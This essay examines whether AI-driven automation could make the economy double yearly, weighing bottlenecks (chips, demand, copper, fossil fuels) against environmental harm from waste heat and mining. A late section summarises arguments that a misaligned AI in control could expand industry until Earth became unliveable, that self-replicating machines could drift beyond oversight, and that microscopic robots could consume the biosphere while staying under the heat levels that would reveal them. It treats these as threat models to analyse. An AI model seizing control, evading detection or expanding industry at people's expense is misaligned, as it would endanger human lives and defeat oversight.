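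In the model's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", however, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double output in under six years. In a blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by the same date, because they expect automation to happen sooner than Jones considers. The forecasts differ largely because they assume different dates for when machines will be able to do each task, which growth theory cannot determine.

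Even steady automation could leave growth slow for decades. Suppose machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and workers can move freely between them. Output is then proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of tasks people still do. The first doubling takes 50 years, and growth is only 2% a year when half the tasks are left. It reaches 10% when a tenth are left and passes 30% only when about 3% are left. Jones likewise concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

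Slow growth today is weak evidence against fast growth later, since the model predicts both. But in the same model, a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the acceleration indefinitely.

British history provides some evidence that economies can escape a bottleneck. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a 2025 study of Britain by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. If the economy had still depended on land as it did before, land rents would have risen sharply, but they stayed almost flat. The post attributes this mainly to steam power and coal, which reduced the need for land by replacing wood, animal feed and other energy grown on farmland. The change required a new source of energy and took generations, so it is weaker evidence that bottlenecks can disappear within a few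 years.

The two sides also measure growth differently. Economists forecast GDP, which weights each product by how much people spend on it. Binder counts physical output because he expects prices to change too much for GDP to be useful. Suppose goods become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, and most of the rest goes to services performed by people. If the output of goods then grew by 70% a year, it would add only 3.5 percentage points to GDP growth. Mines and factories could therefore multiply while GDP grew modestly. The gap between the two measures would be smaller if firms reinvested most of their output, since GDP includes new machines.

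### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add a total of about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average saving on those tasks. For example, if AI takes over 5% of tasks and makes them 15% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.75%. If it takes over half of all tasks with the same saving, total costs fall by 7.5%.

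The share of tasks is the most important assumption, because in this example it could rise twentyfold before reaching 100%. Binder objects that Acemoglu kept the share small by in effect assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. That assumption has become harder to defend. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for open problems in mathematics. But coding and mathematics are still a small part of the economy, and being good at writing code does not make a system able to do physical work such as loading trucks.

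Even if AI automated a much larger share of tasks, Acemoglu's method could not predict an industrial explosion. If AI automated every task and made each 15% cheaper, costs would fall once, by 15%. The method leaves out what happens when industry can manufacture its own workforce and reinvest the output. It is a reasonable way to forecast the effect of limited AI over a decade, but it is of little use for forecasting an economy without human workers.

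### Chips and machine tools

Some inputs may be hard to multiply even when machines do all the work. Binder accepts that the machine tools needed to build more machines would be scarce at first. Advanced chips could be a bigger problem. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls semiconductor manufacturing the most precise manufacturing process that exists. A leading-edge chip factory costs more than $10 billion, and Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that the cost doubles every four years.

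*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, describes several sources of delay. A new factory takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML ships about 65 a year at roughly $300 million each, and customers wait 12 to 18 months. A silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take months in total. A flaw introduced at step 50 may not cause a defect until step 350, so engineers have to run real wafers, find the faults, adjust the process and try again. This has taken leading manufacturers one to two years for each new generation of chips.

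The engineer estimates that annual growth in chip output would rise only from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%, even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to at most 18.2%. He argues that technicians are not the main constraint, since leading factories already run almost automatically apart from repairs. He says the estimate is ultimately a guess, and it covers only the next two or three years.

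Recent experience gives some support to the case for slow growth. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the chip market is growing by only 11% in constant dollars despite strong demand from AI companies, and that higher prices account for most of the rise in sales. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 100 lithography machines a year by 2030, up from about 70. These figures show how slowly the industry responds to high prices today, though neither describes an economy that has been rebuilt to make chips.

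In the discussion under Binder's first article, one reader thought that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year, although he did not expect it to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder answered that his calculation concerns an economy already arranged for growth, not today's economy. In such an economy, he said, chips are a small part of the capital, and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. The reader was not convinced that more spending could expand such a complex industry so fast, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. Another reader distinguished the most advanced chips, which depend on ASML's machines, from older designs that would be much easier to produce in quantity.

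Binder's model shows how the larger industry would help. In an economy growing at rate *g*, a wait of τ years multiplies the capital that an input effectively requires by e^(*g*τ), because more capital has to be under construction at any time. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, a three-year wait means about six times as much capital. Data centres take up only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing mix of industries, so the economy could supply the extra capital.

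But even an input that costs little can hold up production. A carmaker that lacks one cheap chip cannot finish the car. ASML and the specialised suppliers that make its components would also have to double their output each year. The Samsung engineer writes that he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That is a growth rate of about 0.56 a year, almost exactly what Binder's economy would require.

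The number of chips needed also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central assumption is that a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 people, so replacing the American workforce of 165 million would take about 10 million chips. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the total would be a billion chips. Lithography machines could then hold back everything else for years, whereas they might hardly matter if 10 million chips were enough.

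### Who would buy the output

Firms build factories because they expect somebody to want the products. Another reader of Binder's first article pointed out that all production now ultimately serves a person who wants something, and asked who would buy the cars if the economy doubled every month. People without wages might also be unable to buy much, however cheap goods became.

There is enough unmet demand to absorb the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If the economy reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months, consumption would take about five and a half years to grow tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu add that today's large income differences show how much living standards can rise without new inventions.

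Wages might not fall at first either. Binder expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction workers' pay, and he thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. When robots replace these workers, the income from production goes to the owners of the machines, land and mines. Total income still equals the value of what the economy makes, but the owners may have little use for another thousand cars. They could tax themselves, give the goods away, reinvest or stop expanding.

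Binder expects competition to drive reinvestment, because military power depends on industrial capacity. A commenter on his article argued that arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology could absorb any amount of production. The reader who had raised the objection replied that these are special scenarios, not the normal course of an economy.

Rivalry could replace consumer demand, but only if at least two powers have the technology and distrust each other. Even then, a government might decide that it had enough weapons to deter an attack. Growth can continue without household buyers only while somebody sees a reason to expand the whole system. Lack of demand is therefore unlikely to prevent the first three doublings, but much more likely to prevent a thousandfold expansion.

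### Possible does not mean likely

As Vasco Grilo objected, Binder's calculation does not estimate how likely an industrial explosion is. That estimate would have to include the chance that someone develops the necessary AI and robots, that firms can deploy them, that owners reinvest and that governments allow it.

In 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed, Erdil and Besiroglu made one of the most systematic assessments of the arguments against explosive growth. They examined nine, including regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and a preference for goods made by people. They judged regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation each unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and a shortage of new ideas very unlikely to. But they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that in 2021 Tom Davidson tentatively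 put it at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Several obstacles can together be likely to prevent explosive growth even if each one is unlikely to do so alone. If nine independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing it, the chance of getting past all of them would be 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the probabilities this way, because many of the obstacles depend on the same unknown. If σ is high, for example, regulation that keeps people in some jobs and AI's need for supervision both matter less.

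They also tried to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Since the beginning of agriculture, growth has accelerated about thirtyfold and met one major new bottleneck, the rate at which populations grow. From this they calculated a 40% chance that another would appear before growth accelerated another tenfold. They then lowered the figure substantially after looking at particular inputs such as land, energy and capital. A probability based on one event is hardly more than a guess, but no input-output table would show an unforeseen bottleneck either. The fastest national growth they cite is China's, at about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in single years, which is half the rate they call explosive.

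### Lower growth or a later start

Slow adoption mainly delays the start of rapid growth. Binder argues that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The initial shortage of machine tools has the same effect. So do weak links that engineers eventually automate, although automating them could take decades.

Long lead times for chips and factories lower the growth rate because they delay every new generation of machines. Consumption also lowers it by continually diverting output from investment. A lower rate can reduce total growth more than a late start does. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy grows about 365-fold in ten years. If it starts three years late, it grows 62-fold by the end of the same period. If it starts on time but an average construction lag of two years reduces the rate to 0.37, it grows only 40-fold.

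Tasks that machines never learn to do, and a lack of reasons to produce more, would limit how large the economy could become. It might still double every year or two until it reached that limit. After that, it could grow only as fast as people became better at the remaining tasks or found new uses for the output.

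## The case that such growth would make the Earth unliveable

An economy that doubled every year could harm people long before its machines ran short of anything they needed. Mining would expand first, because every new factory needs metal. Carbon dioxide emissions would rise next if the machines ran on coal. By about the tenth doubling, heat from the machines could make much of the planet too hot for people.

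### More copper from poorer ore

Copper shows how quickly mining would have to expand. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and machines, so doubling the stock of both would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. By Binder's figures, mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year, so one doubling would need about 35 years of present output and the next would need 70.

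Miners have already dug up much of the best copper ore. The average grade (the share of copper in the ore) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so a tonne of metal now takes about 200 tonnes of ore. At that grade, the first doubling of the economy would require digging up and crushing 160 billion tonnes of ore. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to contain about 0.37% copper once the economy has doubled and 0.25% once it is five times its present size, when a tonne of copper would take 400 tonnes of that ore. Growing from twice to five times today's size would require 2.4 billion tonnes of copper and between 650 and 960 billion tonnes of ore. These figures exclude the waste rock that open-pit mines remove to reach the ore.

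Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper mostly stops forming separate mineral grains. Its atoms are instead scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Three doublings would need 5.6 billion tonnes, about as much as geologists think exists in all deposits, including undiscovered ones. The seabed would add little. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific holds about 21 billion tonnes of metal-rich nodules, but they contain only 230 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of what the first doubling needs.

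Binder does not expect this to stop growth, and he told Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of the copper cable it replaces but weighs half as much, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Iron is also plentiful. This is a good answer to the worry that the machines would run out of metal, but it is bad news for the environment because a shortage of ore would not stop the mining.

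The pits would take up little room. The 160 billion tonnes of ore for the first doubling, about 60 cubic kilometres, could come from 200 square kilometres of pits 300 metres deep. Most of the harm occurs outside the pits. Sonter and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Drives Extensive Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that from 2005 to 2015 mining caused 11,670 square kilometres of forest loss inside and outside its leases, about 9% of all Amazon forest loss. The effects reached up to 70 kilometres past the lease boundaries as roads and towns followed the mines.

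Rivers carry pollution from mines downstream. *Impacts of Metal Mining on River Systems* (Macklin et al., 2023) estimates that contamination from metal mines affects about 480,000 kilometres of river channels and 23 million people living on floodplains. *Global Threats of Extractive Industries to Vertebrate Biodiversity* (Lamb et al., 2024) finds that mineral extraction threatens 4,642 vertebrate species, nearly 8% of the total, with fish at particularly high risk.

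An automated mine would not need a town for its workers, so it might clear less forest per tonne than these figures suggest. But an economy that doubled in a year would have to mine copper about 35 times as fast as the world does now. Damage per tonne would have to fall by the same factor to keep the yearly harm from rising.

### The climate before the coal

Oil would run out during the second doubling of the world's buildings and machines. Binder estimates that people have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, which leaves roughly 1.5 trillion barrels. The first doubling would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and boilers burn in the meantime. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size.

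Coal would last far longer. Recoverable resources exceed 10 trillion tonnes, compared with about 400 billion tonnes mined so far, and chemical plants can turn coal into liquid fuel. Carbon dioxide emissions limit how much of it can be burned.

Burning fossil fuels now emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions doubled every year along with output, they would total 1.7 trillion tonnes over the first five doublings and 7 trillion over seven. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so seven doublings would add about 3°C to the warming so far. Slower growth to the same size would do more damage, because an economy that doubled every two years would burn fuel for twice as long at each stage and emit twice as much.

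Whether anyone would burn that much coal depends partly on how much it would speed up growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder calculates that a robot economy could grow at a continuous rate of up to 1.15 a year with today's mix of energy sources, but only 0.48 if it ran on today's solar panels. Solar farms take much more equipment to build, so more of the economy's output has to go into its power supply. If both economies grew at these rates for three years, the first would be 31 times its original size and the second about four times.

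Anyone competing for industrial or military power would thus have a strong reason to choose fossil fuels, at least until solar panels improved enough to match them. Binder warns that burning fossil fuels would cause vast emissions long before reserves ran out. Avoiding those emissions would take either a clean source of power that could grow as quickly as fossil fuels, or an agreement to limit their use, which the fastest-growing countries would have an incentive to break.

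### How waste heat warms the planet

A clean power source would eliminate carbon dioxide emissions but not waste heat. Motors, furnaces and computers eventually turn the energy they use into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much warming this heat would cause.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the whole surface of the Earth. Greenhouse gases from human activity have a radiative forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much, so waste heat has very little effect on the global climate today. But six doublings of power from fuels or nuclear reactions would bring waste heat to 2.6 watts per square metre, about the same as the forcing from greenhouse gases today, and ten doublings would bring it to 41 watts.

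The warming follows from the balance between heat arriving and heat leaving. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface is four times as large as the disc that catches the light, and the planet reflects about 30% of it, so the average square metre absorbs 238 watts. According to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature *T*, measured in kelvins, which are degrees above absolute zero. If σ is the constant in that law and τ is the share of the radiation that in effect escapes through the atmosphere, the balance without waste heat is

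238 = τσ*T*₀⁴

With *Q* watts of waste heat per square metre, the planet has to warm by Δ*T* until it radiates the extra heat away:

238 + *Q* = τσ(*T*₀ + Δ*T*)⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes τ and σ, which leaves

Δ*T* = *T*₀[(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

The average surface temperature *T*₀ is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. For small amounts of heat, the formula gives about 0.3°C of warming per watt.

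| Doublings of non-solar power | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C |
| 7 | 5.1 | 1.5°C |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C |

Balbi and Lingam use research on heat stress and extinction to judge what such warming would do. One modelling study found that about 6°C of rapid warming might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 12°C, large regions would be too hot for people and most other mammals to survive. At about 42°C, the planet might enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it could lose much of its water. In the table, warming reaches these levels after roughly nine, ten and twelve doublings.

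These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula treats the atmosphere as unchanged. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 4 watts per square metre, to eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. That is more than twice as much warming per watt as the formula gives. Balbi and Lingam also regard their result as an underestimate.

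The oceans would delay the warming, but not for long. At ten doublings, one year's waste heat would be enough to warm the top 70 metres of the sea by about 6°C.

Solar power adds less heat, because the sunlight reaches the Earth anyway. Panels still warm the planet if they absorb light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly dark and efficient panels would add up to 30% as much heat as a fuel-burning or nuclear plant of the same output.

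Energy use also need not double each time output does. If each doubling of output took only 50% more energy, ten doublings would multiply energy use by 58. Waste heat would then be 2.3 watts per square metre, slightly less than today's greenhouse forcing. Such savings would be hard to find in heavy industry, however. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, and Binder notes that this ratio has barely changed in decades. An economy that kept building smelters, mines and robots of the same design would save little energy. To save more, it would have to make lighter machines, recycle more, or switch to products that need less material.

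Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect energy use to fall before it rises. AI could eliminate waste, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships, but production would then grow because it had become cheaper. In their illustration, energy use passes the Earth's limit once AI-run production is about ten times as large as today's human-run production. They do not derive this figure from data, and by the formula above a tenfold rise in energy use would cause only about 0.1°C of direct warming.

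### A thousand years or sixty-seven

Estimates of when waste heat would become dangerous differ mainly because they assume different growth rates. The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam, who study how long technological civilisations can last on any Earth-like planet, consider energy growth of 1 to 3% a year. Even at 1%, warming would become dangerous within about a thousand years of the start of industrial growth. At 2%, close to the historical average, energy use would double ten times from today's level in about 350 years.

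In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They work out how much power it would take to keep the planet at 373 kelvins and divide that by present energy use. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 10, and dividing 10 by the growth rate of 0.15 gives 67 years.

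The calculation has a small error in its starting temperature. A logarithm of 10 implies that the Earth starts at about 255 kelvins, or −18°C. That is the planet's temperature as measured from space, but the boiling point applies to the surface, which is at 288 kelvins. Correcting this lowers the logarithm to 9.3 and the time to 62 years.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. AI's electricity use has risen by about 15% a year over the last five years, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith apply AI's growth rate to all the energy that people use, including fuel for cars and heating. If the 15% growth applied only to AI's energy use, the Earth's surface would take about 100 years to reach boiling point. Either way, the calculation extends five years of growth in a small industry over several generations.

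On the other hand, boiling is far too late a threshold because people could not survive until then, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, the formula would give 6°C of warming after 42 years and 12°C after 47. The paper also leaves out carbon dioxide, which would cause serious warming much sooner if the power came from coal.

Both boiling the oceans and 12°C of direct warming would require a suitable source of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium at about 644,000 exajoules, roughly a thousand years' supply at the present rate. If energy use grew 15% a year, that supply would run out in about 34 years, after use had doubled just over seven times. Reactors that use uranium more thoroughly could extend this somewhat. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides less power than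 the calculation requires for boiling the oceans. The scenario therefore depends on nuclear fusion, which no one has yet made into a commercial power source, or on power beamed down from space. Fusion would not run short of fuel, because the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater could supply more than 20 million times as much energy as the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium combined.

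Fast growth makes the argument about dates less important. If energy use doubled every year, as it might in Binder's economy, ten doublings would take ten years. Starting from half the energy use would delay the same warming by just one year.

Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is still so far from them. They may be right, but such growth could still endanger people. At 30% a year, the lowest rate they call explosive, the economy would double ten times in 26 years. If energy use kept pace and came from fusion, the planet would warm by at least 12°C in that time, and factories could keep expanding despite the heat.

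Shulman takes the heat limit more seriously, although he also expects very fast growth. The summary of *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, describes waste heat as the Earth's hardest limit to engineer around. Shulman suggests that the planet could sustain about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand now. For 8 billion people, this is about 16 watts per square metre. The formula gives a disastrous 4.6°C of warming if all this power came from fusion, and at most 1.4°C if it came from ideal solar panels. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the power source, and on whether those in charge would stop at the safe amount.

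### What machines can do without

People would normally have a reason to stop such growth, because they have to live in the climate it creates. Machines do not breathe, drink or eat crops. Oxygen and moisture corrode their metal parts, and most can work in heat that would kill a person.

A fully automated economy would still have some use for a cool planet, because power plants and computers work better when they can shed heat easily. The effect is modest, however. A power plant with steam at 800 kelvins can convert at most 62.5% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 300 kelvins. If the surroundings warmed by 12°C, enough to make large regions deadly for people, the maximum would fall to 61%, reducing the plant's output by about one-fortieth.

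Farmland could disappear even if the climate did not change. A hectare of good wheat yields about 8 tonnes a year, or less than half a watt of food energy per square metre, while the solar panels in Binder's design deliver about 40 watts per square metre. Owners of machines could therefore pay far more for flat, sunny land than farmers could. Covering all the world's land with these panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, some 300 times what people use today. Energy use could therefore double only about eight times on ground-based solar power, and the panels would start to displace forests and farms well before the eighth doubling.

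People who own the machines would presumably keep enough land to feed themselves. All the food people eat supplies only about 1 terawatt of power, and a society hundreds of times richer than ours could easily set fields and forests aside. The danger is greater for people who own nothing and can't outbid the machines' owners for land. It is also greater if nobody who needs food is in charge.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a misaligned AI that had taken control could kill people without hating them. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and more machines, so the AI would keep adding power plants and computers. The rate at which the planet can shed heat would eventually limit this growth on Earth, and people would die as a side effect of industry running as hot as its equipment allowed.

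The physics in this argument is sound, as the table above suggests, provided that the AI has fusion or something like it. The assumption that the AI would care so little about people is open to dispute. It could spare them while giving up very little, because Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as the Earth does. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough. Yudkowsky answered this objection in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He wrote that rich people do not give strangers money just because they would hardly miss it, and that an AI would need a reason to give up even a tiny share. The first factories would also be on Earth, where leaving room for people might slow expansion when growth matters most.

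Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen believe that machines would make the planet unliveable even if their makers gave them harmless goals. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material the machines are made of. Ellen sets out much of the reasoning in *The Control Problem* (2023). Machines that maintain and replace themselves will change over time through faults, repairs and redesigns. Changes that help the machines last and multiply will become more common, whatever the designers wanted. Some of those changes will make the surroundings more suitable for manufacturing machines, which involves temperatures, pressures and chemicals that people cannot tolerate. A control system could prevent this only if it detected and corrected every harmful effect, and Landry and Ellen argue that no system could model the world well enough to do so.

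The NASA team had a similar worry about its lunar factories. But this kind of selection can happen only if machines pass on differences to the next generation. Engineers can check digital instructions for errors each time a machine copies them, and Moore had already recommended exact copies for this reason. Machines can also create the conditions they need inside a building. A steel furnace runs at more than 1,500°C in an inhabited town, and chip factories keep their air far cleaner than the air outside. Landry and Ellen make a stronger argument when they say that small side effects could accumulate unnoticed over centuries. But they have not shown that control must fail, which would require proving that no amount of monitoring is enough.

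The most extreme version of the argument concerns microscopic robots. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, examined whether they could turn all living things into more robots. Rock would be a poor raw material because it contains so little energy, whereas plants and animals provide both carbon for building and fuel. Freitas estimated that such a robot might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If heat were no problem and the robots were spread evenly around the world at the start, they could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

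The heat the robots released would make them detectable. Freitas assumed that they would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed. They would need about 20 months to process all living matter if they were to add no more than about 4°C to global warming, roughly the point at which he thought climate measurements would immediately reveal them. Faster robots would release more heat per second and be easier to detect. The formula above gives a similar answer. Processing all 5 trillion tonnes of living matter in 20 months would release about 19 watts per square metre, enough for roughly 5°C of warming.

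This limits how fast the robots could work in secret, but it would not prevent them from finishing, and 4°C of warming in under two years would itself be a catastrophe. Freitas thought such robots were very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so difficult to design. Freitas and Merkle later reported his conclusion that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to build. Mines, smelters and power plants need no such detection because anyone can see them, but early warning would help little unless people were still able to act on it. Freitas considered "our determination and readiness to stop them" the most important limit on his robots.

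## The case that the damage could be avoided

Automation does not make this damage inevitable. Most of it comes from burning fuel, adding heat beyond what the sun supplies, and expanding without limit on one planet. Engineers could change the power source or move heavy industry into space, and an economy could stop growing once it produced enough for everyone. These changes are difficult to make before the damage is done, because whoever makes them early may fall behind those who don't.

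### How much heat solar panels add

Solar panels warm the planet mainly by darkening the ground. Suppose they covered a tenth of all land, about 15 million square kilometres, which is roughly the area of today's cropland. At 40 watts per square metre, the output of Binder's design, they would supply about 600 terawatts, 30 times what people use today.

The extra heat depends on what the panels cover. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If desert sand reflects 35% of this and a panel reflects 10%, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did. Averaged over the whole Earth, the extra heat from all the panels would be about 1.5 watts per square metre, enough for 0.4°C of direct warming. On grassland that reflects 20%, the average would be 0.6 watts per square metre and the warming 0.2°C. Water vapour and melting ice could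 more than double the warming, although the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway, which reduces the extra heat.

Fusion plants that turned 40% of their heat into electricity would cause about 0.9°C of direct warming at the same output, so solar power would cut this warming by between a half and four-fifths. Balbi and Lingam's more favourable comparison assumed perfectly efficient panels. Binder's panels deliver only a fifth of the sunlight as electricity, so they darken five times as much ground for the same output.

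Some estimates for solar power go much further. *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations* (Shulman 2020) suggests that solar power could supply a thousand times present energy use with less environmental harm than fossil fuels, once storage and distribution become cheap enough. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times present use. But all the world's land receives at most 30,000 terawatts of sunlight, 1,500 times what people use. A thousandfold increase would take two-thirds of that sunlight, and a 3,000-fold increase would take twice the total, so most of the panels would have to float on the sea. Forests and farms would be gone long before an economy reached these limits on what machines could capture.

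### What it costs to give up fossil fuels

A power source's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that relied on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, however cheap everything else became. In general, the growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time.

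Binder calculates a similar payback time for each industry, counting everything it needs from its suppliers. Electricity generation now takes about a month to produce enough to replace its own capital, about as long as machine-tool manufacturing. If today's type of solar farm supplied all the power, the payback time for electricity would rise to 1.57 years. Power generation alone would then limit growth to 0.64 a year. The needs of other industries would lower the limit for the whole economy to 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 with today's mix of energy sources.

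Renewables are already cheaper than fossil fuels, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out, but more of their cost comes at the start. The owner of a solar farm pays for nearly all of it up front and gets the money back over 25 years. That is a good investment when interest rates are 5%, but a poor one when the same equipment could double itself in a year.

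After three years at these rates, the economy that burned fossil fuels would be more than seven times as large as the solar one. If emissions rose in step with output, it would also have released about 1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the whole planet by a further 0.45°C.

The real advantage would probably be smaller. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but replacing oil with them would take extra equipment. Construction lags also narrow the gap. With an average lag of half a year, the two growth rates fall to about 0.78 and 0.39 a year. The lower rate fits Binder's later estimate that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Three years of growth at these rates multiplies the economies by about ten and three, which still leaves a threefold industrial advantage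 that would be hard to give up.

### Panels built to last a year

Binder thinks engineers could remove this penalty by making solar panels much flimsier. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. His design is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields, that machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film weighs only 100 grams per square metre and contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystal that works in layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

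Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules, and the cables and voltage converters add 1.9. At 40 watts per square metre, the panel generates this much energy in 1.7 days. This rises to 10.4 days if the system also carries power 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night in iron-air batteries, which release energy as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron.

The factories that make all this need energy too, and in a fast-growing economy most factories are too new to have produced much. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

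*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The second term in the brackets is the energy used to build the factories, which rises with *g* because faster growth gives each factory less time to make up for that energy. Solving for *g* gives about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise this to 16 days, and slow transport raises it to about a month. Shulman reached a similar figure, one month, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He started from the best thin-film panels in sunny deserts, which already generate as much energy as was used to make them in about two-thirds of a year, and assumed roughly another tenfold improvement.

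With power this easy to build, other industries would limit growth. Binder finds that free energy would allow the economy to grow at a rate of about 1.5 a year, compared with 1.15 on today's energy sources. An economy that relied on coal would then grow more slowly, so competition would favour clean power. This is the strongest argument that an automated economy could avoid a climate disaster, because it does not depend on anyone's restraint.

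However, the panels exist only as a design, which Binder developed with help from the AI model Claude. Nobody has yet deployed perovskite cells of this kind at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst to last a year that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. There is plenty of room for error, since even if the panels, batteries and factories took ten times as much energy to build, power alone would still allow growth of about 3 a year. Timing is a more serious problem, because the incentive to burn fossil fuels would be strongest in the first few years, before anyone could make such panels in quantity.

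Materials would become scarce only at very large scales. The table compares what the system needs, in millions of tonnes, with known reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably work today.

| | 100 terawatts (1.7% of land) | 1,000 terawatts (17% of land) | 6,000 terawatts (all land) | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
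| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Iodine and caesium would run short first. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher cost, and Binder expects engineers could design cells without caesium. He writes that copper would become a constraint only after panels had covered most of the land, which is true only if miners find much more copper. Known copper resources, a broader measure than reserves, come to 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for only about 28% of the land.

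The film would also harm the land more than an ordinary solar farm does, because almost nothing can grow under an opaque sheet stapled to the soil, while grass can grow under raised panels. A tenth of all land is more than one and a half times the area of the Sahara, so even if the panels went to deserts first, they would destroy the habitat of most desert plants and animals. Batteries waste some of the energy they store, so supplying steady power through the night would take about a third more panels.

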